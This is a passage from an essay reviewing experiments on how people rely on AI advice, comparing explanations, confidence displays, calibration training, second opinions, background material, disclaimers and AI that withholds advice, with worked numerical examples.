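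More detail about how an AI reached its answer does not solve the problem either. Mishra and colleagues studied an AI that combines several types of input. Participants who were shown information about each type separately followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of right advice but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. If wrong advice became no more persuasive, this pattern would help even the stronger user in the worked example. But a non-significant change may not be zero, and the researchers found no improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

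Mishra and colleagues suggest that neither kind of information helped people work out whether the advice was correct. They cite Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation is most useful when the reader can use it to confirm or reject the answer. Readers could do this for the law school questions and the periodic table question. A novice looking at a mole or an X-ray may be unable to check even a truthful explanation, because checking it requires the skill they lack.

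### Explanations that address the user's own answer

The explanations in the medical-student, visual-puzzle and law school experiments were the same whatever the person had answered. Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations gave reasons to doubt the AI's answer but did not discuss the user's answer. A contrastive explanation would compare the two answers and explain why the model gave its own rather than the user's.

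Suppose a user is sure that a rash is their usual spring allergy, and a symptom checker suggests a reaction to a new soap. An ordinary explanation might be that the rash is red and itchy, which fits both causes. A contrastive explanation might be that the user's allergy normally comes with watering eyes, which they have not mentioned this time. The user can check this without medical training. If their eyes are watering and they forgot to mention it, the symptom checker lacked an important fact and they can reasonably keep their answer. If their eyes are not watering, they have a specific reason to reconsider.

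This kind of explanation could help a novice who is confident and right notice what the model has missed. It could also do more harm than an ordinary explanation, because a wrong model's fluent criticism of the user's answer may be especially persuasive, and people who already doubt their expertise may accept it without checking.

The two-batch experiment outlined earlier could settle this if, at each confident disagreement, the software randomly showed no explanation, an ordinary one or a contrastive one. The AI would need to be wrong in about half of these disagreements so that the researchers could estimate $d_R$ and $d_W$ equally well. The second batch, without explanations, would then test Lu and Yin's original hope about later reliance. If explanations work as they intended, people who have seen explanations of a good model's disagreements should continue to rely on it. For people who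 over-rely, it would matter more whether seeing explanations of a bad model's disagreements leads them to rely on it less.

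## Tests of other design responses

An explanation helps only users who can check it, and novices often cannot. Designers can instead help users learn how accurate their own judgments are, tell them how accurate the model is, give them independent evidence about the question, or change how and when the model gives advice. Researchers have tested all four approaches, usually to reduce over-reliance. Anything that makes people ignore the model reduces over-reliance, so a drop in how often they follow wrong advice means little unless the study also reports how often they follow correct advice.

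The difference between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice is a simple measure of how well they tell the two apart. Suppose people follow 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a gap of 20 percentage points. A warning that lowers both figures by 15 points leaves the gap at 20, so people rely on the model less but are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

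### Calibrating users' confidence in themselves

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy. They measure miscalibration by sorting a person's $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group $g$, containing $n_g$ answers, they take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then average these differences across the groups:

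$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|.$$

Suppose someone is 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of another ten, and gets six right in each group. Their calibration error is the average of 0.3 and 0, or 0.15. Someone who gave the same ratings but got nine right in each group would also score 0.15, although the first person is overconfident and the second is underconfident.

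Ma and colleagues first compared three ways to calibrate people's confidence, without any AI: having them consider the opposite of their answer, having them treat the answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both improved calibration, but people found the first more demanding and liked it less. In a later experiment with an AI, calibration reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy but did not reduce over-reliance. This could be because most participants had been overconfident, and people who learn to doubt their own answers accept more advice, including wrong advice.

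Users who feel they lack expertise may need the opposite correction. Someone who believes their confident answers are right 60% of the time, when the real figure is 90%, will defer to a model that is right 80% of the time, even though the model is usually wrong when they disagree. Feedback on their real accuracy should help, but there is little evidence so far that it does. In *Knowing About Knowing*, people who had underestimated themselves kept fewer right answers after a lesson than before it, though the drop may have been due to chance.

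Feedback also requires practice questions with known answers, and accuracy on practice cases may not carry over to a user's own symptoms. Thinking about the opposite doesn't require known answers, but telling people to look for reasons they might be wrong is poor advice for those who are right and already defer too readily.

### Accuracy figures and confidence displays

Lu and Yin's second experiment showed that telling people how accurate a model is affects their reliance on it, but an overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared such a figure with information about each case. In the study, 272 people predicted whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, and the rest saw answers from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40.

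Among those with the AI, one group saw only its answers, and another also knew that it was 80% accurate. A third group saw its confidence in each answer. The last group saw its accuracy on similar people, as estimated by a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that the figures shown to the last two groups were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four.

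The table compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its answers. A figure of 2 means the group's odds were twice as high.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong, low figure shown | AI wrong, high figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this answer | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

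The overall figure seems to have made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, although only the increase for right advice was statistically significant. The case-by-case figures did what a good warning should, as long as they were accurate. When they were misleading, people followed wrong advice much more than if they had seen no figure at all. (All the effects in the bottom two rows are significant.)

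On balance, the case-by-case figures helped. People working alone were right 78% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers raised this to only 79%, and also seeing its overall accuracy raised it to just under 80%. People shown confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time, and those shown the AI's accuracy on similar people were right 81.5% of the time, so both groups did slightly better than the AI. But everyone in this experiment learned the right answer after each decision, so they could find out how far to trust the display, which users without feedback cannot do.

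Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues examined misleading displays more closely in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label suited the answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label suited the answer and by 2 points when it was reversed.

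If the ratios that Fregosi and colleagues publish are ordinary odds, they imply the following.

| | High-confidence label | Low-confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: people corrected a wrong answer | 65% | 14% |
| AI wrong: people gave up a right answer | 32% | 12% |

People seem to have followed the confidence label, and they did well when it was accurate. When correct advice had a low-confidence label, they kept 86% of their mistakes. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label was inaccurate, since they rated advice with accurate labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, which could explain the difference if more of the accurate labels were high.

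Every participant saw labels on every puzzle, so the 20-point gain does not show that a label is better than none. The fitting and misleading labels were also on different puzzles, shown in the same order to everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles' difficulty.

A reanalysis of these data could reveal more about confident disagreement than the published analysis does. The dataset is public, and participants rated their confidence before seeing the advice. If they were right about a quarter of the time on their own, as people were in a pilot study, the AI contradicted a right answer roughly 480 times. The reanalysis could show how often people gave up answers they had felt sure of, and whether a low label made them less likely to do so.

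Even when a confidence display is perfectly calibrated, some wrong answers get a high score. One in ten answers marked 90% will be wrong, for example, and users are especially likely to accept those mistakes.

### Practice at finding the model's mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* tested whether people rely on a model more sensibly after looking for its errors. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its verdict. Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants did an exercise with eight more reviews. In it, they said whether the AI was right, corrected its highlighting, and then learned what they had missed.

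The exercise did not work as the researchers had hoped. Before it, when people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 38% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Afterwards, they adopted right answers 30% of the time and wrong answers 39% of the time. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. People who saw the AI's mistakes at the start of the exercise had the largest drop in following right advice, from 43% to 29%, and followed wrong advice about as often as before.

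One likely problem is that the exercise made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI was right on half of the reviews in the exercise and 80% of the others. Participants already underrated the AI, guessing that it was right on fewer than 60% of reviews. But the exercise may not have caused the decline. The changes between batches did not differ significantly across the groups, including one that judged the eight extra reviews without feedback. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so participants may simply have become tired.

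### Second opinions

A user who cannot check an answer can still ask for a second opinion. The user in the earlier example is right 90% of the time when confident, but this chance falls to 69% when a model that is right 80% of the time disagrees. Suppose a second adviser is also right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the other two. If it agrees with the user, the user's chance of being right rises to 90%, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 36%. For a user whose confident answers are right 60% of the time, the model's disagreement lowers the chance to 27%, which the second adviser then raises to 60% by agreeing with the user or lowers to 9% by disagreeing. In both cases, the second opinion can change which answer the user should give, and the user needs no skill to use it.

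In the first of three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*, second opinions reduced over-reliance on an AI but did not significantly change accuracy. The 428 participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw the answers of an AI that was right on 15, and most also saw another person's judgement. The second opinions reduced over-reliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations and increased under-reliance by 0.14 to 0.22. The increase in under-reliance was smaller, but it cancelled the benefit because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

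Participants cut their reliance on the AI most when they saw the least useful second opinions, which came from peers who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. These peers contradicted the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews, but the AI was wrong on only five, so they could have been right on 11 at most, while the AI was right on 15. Participants received no feedback that would have shown them how poor these opinions were.

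People followed the AI less when the peer contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. People whose peer agreed with the AI followed it no more than people who saw no second opinion. An experiment with 516 people found much the same whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

In the last experiment, 336 people worked on the same reviews, and some could press a button to see a second opinion. Among everyone who had the button, over-reliance again fell and under-reliance rose. Among those who pressed it, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People chose whether to press the button, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that a second opinion is more useful to someone who already has doubts.

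Asking a second AI model is easy, but two models may share mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, and a user who is right may get the same wrong answer from both.

### Background material

Users may be able to check an answer themselves if they have the right facts. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, used questions that need two pieces of information. One asked for the non-Swedish actress in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI's answer was Alicia Vikander, and it showed a passage about the film that did not mention she is Swedish. Some participants also saw a passage with the missing fact.

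Each of the 95 participants judged ten answers, seven of them right. Reading background material lowered agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47% and left agreement with right answers at 88%. A good intervention should widen the gap between these two rates, and this one widened it from 27 points to 41.

Even so, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers when the page they were reading contained the evidence against those answers. Highlighting the relevant sentences made no difference. Background also seemed to make people more confident in their judgements, including the wrong ones, for which average confidence rose from 3.55 to 3.89 out of 5. Goyal and colleagues report this as a finding, but its p-value of .03 is above the .01 threshold they set to allow for multiple tests.

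The researchers knew in advance which passage each question needed, but a real system would have to find it and would sometimes fail. Another group saw a mix of useful passages and passages that were on topic but did not help. They agreed with 93% of right answers when the passage was useful and 74% when it was not, so a poor search could cause under-reliance. They agreed with 53% of wrong answers when the passage was useful and 60% when it was not, a difference that was not significant.

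### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Language models often come with a warning to check what they write. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested such a disclaimer and two other changes to the advice in a study of 400 people. One change highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The other removed the final answer but left the reasoning, so users had to work out the recommended answer themselves. Participants answered two law school logic questions before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random.

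| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting mostly reduced reliance on all answers, right or wrong. Its colours showed how predictable each word was, not how likely the answer was to be wrong. The disclaimer did best, and was the only change that scored significantly better than the ordinary answer on the researchers' overall measure, the ratio of the first column to the second (p = .04). But they made 36 comparisons across their tasks and measures, so one or two would probably reach p < .05 by chance.

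The disclaimer also warrants caution because it was the same sentence every time, so it contained no information about which answers were wrong. It could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by making them think harder, but people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a permanent disclaimer.

The benefit did not appear in a second task, in which the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Following the advice was defined as moving more than halfway to the model's number. The disclaimer lowered the rate of following from 80% to 74% for good advice and from 61% to 53% for bad advice, but neither change was significant. People who had to calculate the model's number themselves followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. The disclaimer may have seemed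 to help only with the logic questions because they contain everything needed to check an answer, while a photograph of a jar does not.

On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had chosen wrongly whether to follow the model than when they had chosen correctly (p = .02). Feeling surer after taking advice is therefore not a good reason to think that taking it was right.

### AI that sometimes withholds advice

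A model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, but on only 10 of the 20 it is least sure of. If it withholds those 20 answers, 70 of the remaining 80 are right, and a user who follows them all accepts 10 wrong answers instead of 20. The user must answer the other 20 questions alone. A user who gets 12 of them right ends up with 82 right answers instead of 80, but one who gets 6 right ends up with 76. Withholding therefore helps only users who do better than the model on the questions it skips.

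In a preregistered experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues studied how withholding some advice affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions without feedback. For half of them, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. These participants had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, but the software chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from each participant's own choice.

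| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt most expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding differed significantly between the two groups (p = .016), but the drop among people who felt less expert was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to withholding, so how expert they felt seems to have mattered more.

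Withholding some advice seems to have stopped self-described experts from losing interest. On questions they had first got wrong, they accepted about 60% of the advice early on in both conditions. Later they accepted 67% with withholding and 41% without. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because these participants reported less of it when the AI sometimes withheld advice. By their own estimate, though, the reduction in effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

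The AI's advice was always good, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. Accepting more advice helped where people had chosen badly and otherwise made no difference. The most likely drawback of initially withholding advice from people who felt less expert is that they later reject some good advice.

The experiment bears on Lu and Yin's inference. When the AI always advised, people who felt less expert accepted advice that contradicted them almost twice as often as those who felt expert. Among the experts in that condition, the number of earlier disagreements did not predict how much advice they accepted later, which suggests that people who feel inexpert are not the only ones who ignore past disagreements. This comparison involved only about half of the 115 experts and did not separate confident disagreements from others. Participants rated their confidence before every piece of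 advice, so the researchers could still analyze confident disagreements separately for both groups.

### Users who cannot check the answer

A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis needs a warning that appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones and takes no medical knowledge to understand. Neither a fixed disclaimer nor an overall accuracy figure meets both conditions. Practice at finding errors would help only if the model's mistakes followed a pattern the patient could recognise later. In tests so far, the error-finding exercise, highlighted words and second opinions shown with every answer mostly made people less willing to follow advice, whether it was good or bad.

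Background material can enable some of these users to check the AI's answers. It helps those who lack a fact, such as an actress's nationality, but not those who lack a skill, such as recognising a melanoma.

Accurate confidence scores are the most promising option for the rest, and independent second opinions on request are a weaker one. A low score could be especially useful to the user Lu and Yin worry about, who is confident and right but defers to the model. It would give that user a reason to keep their answer even if they don't feel expert. The logic puzzles give some support for this, since people gave up far fewer right answers when wrong advice was labelled low-confidence. But inaccurate scores would mislead these users badly, and without feedback they would have no way to notice.
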